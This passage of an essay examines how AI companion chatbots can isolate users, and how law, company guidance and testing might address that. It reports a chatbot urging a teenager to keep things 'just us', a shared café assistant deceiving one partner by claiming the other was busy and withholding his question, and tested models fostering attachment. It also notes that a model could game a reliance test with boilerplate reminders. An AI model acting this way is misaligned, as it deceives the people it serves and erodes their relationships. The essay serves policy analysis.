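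Enforcement has so far tended to rely on older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. Such an order can reveal what a company measures, but doesn't itself forbid anything.

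### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how the company's models should behave, has included a section headed "Respect real-world ties" since October 2025. Under this section, the assistant should support users' connections to the wider world, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. The section's examples cover loneliness, emotional closeness and relationship advice. A model that followed it would not have told Adam Raine to keep things "just us".

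Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, lists "fostering isolation" among corrosive behaviours. It allows reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The father with the broken phone would probably endorse relying on an assistant for repairs, but might hesitate if he noticed that his daughter no longer heard from him.

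The constitution also covers people who are not Claude's principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. This guidance is a better starting point for dealing with a sister who calls about their father's care than the instructions Li and Shi tested.

Neither document fully covers an assistant whose two users confide in it separately. A rule to respect Maya's relationships might lead the assistant to encourage her to talk to Tom, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant may hold back Tom's question because it expects a quarrel.

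### How companies and outsiders test for reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI published results from a test of emotional reliance, which uses difficult conversations with users who show signs of unhealthy attachment. An automated grader judged that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before each release, which helps fill a gap that the withdrawn GPT-4o update had exposed.

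The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations and built the grader. The test also scores the model's replies, not their effects on people. A model could pass by adding a sentence about the value of friends to every answer, though the MIT and OpenAI trial produced little evidence that such reminders help.

Outside researchers have also built tests, such as INTIMA, which researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025. It gives models 368 messages like those people send to AI companions and checks whether the replies encourage attachment or set limits. All the models tested, which included versions of Gemma, Phi, Claude and OpenAI's o3-mini, encouraged attachment much more often than they set limits. Those models are now old, and a single reply can't show whether a person will see less of their friends.

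All of these tests involve one user. A test for a shared assistant could adapt Yang and colleagues' simulated company. One simulated user would ask the assistant to raise an awkward matter with another, and the researchers would check whether the message arrived, whether it kept its meaning, and what the assistant said if it had not passed the message on. They could then train one copy of the model on both users' ratings and see whether it withheld more messages than a copy without this training. This would cost less than a trial on real couples, and it would measure conduct that existing rules don't cover.

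### Maya and Tom under these rules

The café assistant told Tom that Maya was busy when it had never asked her. Which of these rules would apply?

New York's and California's laws probably wouldn't apply, because an assistant that handles rotas and accounts is not obviously a companion. If they did, the company could comply by telling Maya and Tom that they were talking to a machine, which they already know. Washington's rules on manipulation protect minors. China's draft covers services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally, so whether it applied might depend on the assistant's manner.

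The EU's ban has the best chance of covering this case. Telling Tom that Maya was busy was deceptive, and it led him to drop a question he would otherwise have pursued. A regulator could call the harm significant if the partnership collapsed and both lost their savings, but that would be much harder to argue if they only stopped being friends. The ban would also be hard to apply to an assistant that told no lies but suggested, forty times in a year, that this was not a good moment to talk.

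A human who worked for both of them would face stricter rules. Under American agency law, as summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, someone who acts for two principals in a transaction between them must tell each that they also act for the other. The agent must also deal fairly with both and disclose facts that would reasonably affect their judgment, unless a principal has agreed not to hear them. Withholding Tom's question would be hard to reconcile with that duty. But under the *Restatement* a computer program is a tool and cannot be an agent, so a court would have to place the duty on the company that runs it. A legislature could impose the duty directly, which would suit shared assistants better than a three-hour reminder.

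The law once protected marriages more directly. A husband or wife could sue an outsider who had destroyed the love in their marriage, a claim called alienation of affections. Friends, siblings and business partners never had this protection. California abolished the claim in 1939, and most other states have done the same, partly because people used it for blackmail and partly because it treated a spouse's affection as property. North Carolina still allows such suits, but only against a natural person, not a company.

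That history is a reason for caution about letting people sue over a lost relationship. Tom would have to prove that the assistant, rather than his own temper or the strain of running a café, had ended his friendship with Maya. The company would want to defend itself by showing the court what Maya had said about him in private.

### Free speech, privacy and paternalism

American courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. A ban on telling users that their mothers are controlling would be such a law, even though the statement is sometimes true and useful. The court in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech, but even if they don't, users have a strong interest in being able to ask for frank advice. Courts are more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose plain facts, which may be one reason legislators favour notices.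 Rules against lying to users or concealing messages from them would also be easier to defend than rules about which opinions a chatbot may give.

Privacy is a harder problem in the Adams case. To protect Suzanne, OpenAI would have had to detect the danger in her son's conversations and warn her or the police. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient and sees perhaps thirty people a week. If OpenAI scanned the conversations of 500 million weekly users and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 50,000 people a week, many of them for ordinary complaints about their mothers.

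Protecting weaker ties would require even more monitoring. A company can't tell whether Maya and Tom are drifting apart without recording how often they talk, and a hacker, an advertiser or a divorce lawyer might want that record. Age limits raise a similar problem, because an app has to check everyone's age to find the children.

One objection to such rules is that they are paternalistic, since adults may choose their own company. Some people prefer a chatbot to their relatives, sometimes with good reason. A model that always defended the family would fail a woman with a violent partner, and it would fail some teenagers too. A rule that a chatbot must never encourage a minor to keep something from a parent would protect a boy like Adam Raine but could endanger a girl whose father hits her. Washington's law mentions other trusted adults as well as parents, so a chatbot could send her to a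 teacher. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children because he feared that it might in effect ban minors from using them.

These objections are much weaker against rules about training. A regulator could require companies to record which signals they train on and how they choose between versions of an assistant. It could also require them to test whether each new version withholds more messages between users than the one it replaced. These rules would not forbid any opinion, open anyone's private conversations or stop Ana from avoiding her brother. They would work only if inspectors could understand the records, which the auditors at X-corp could not.
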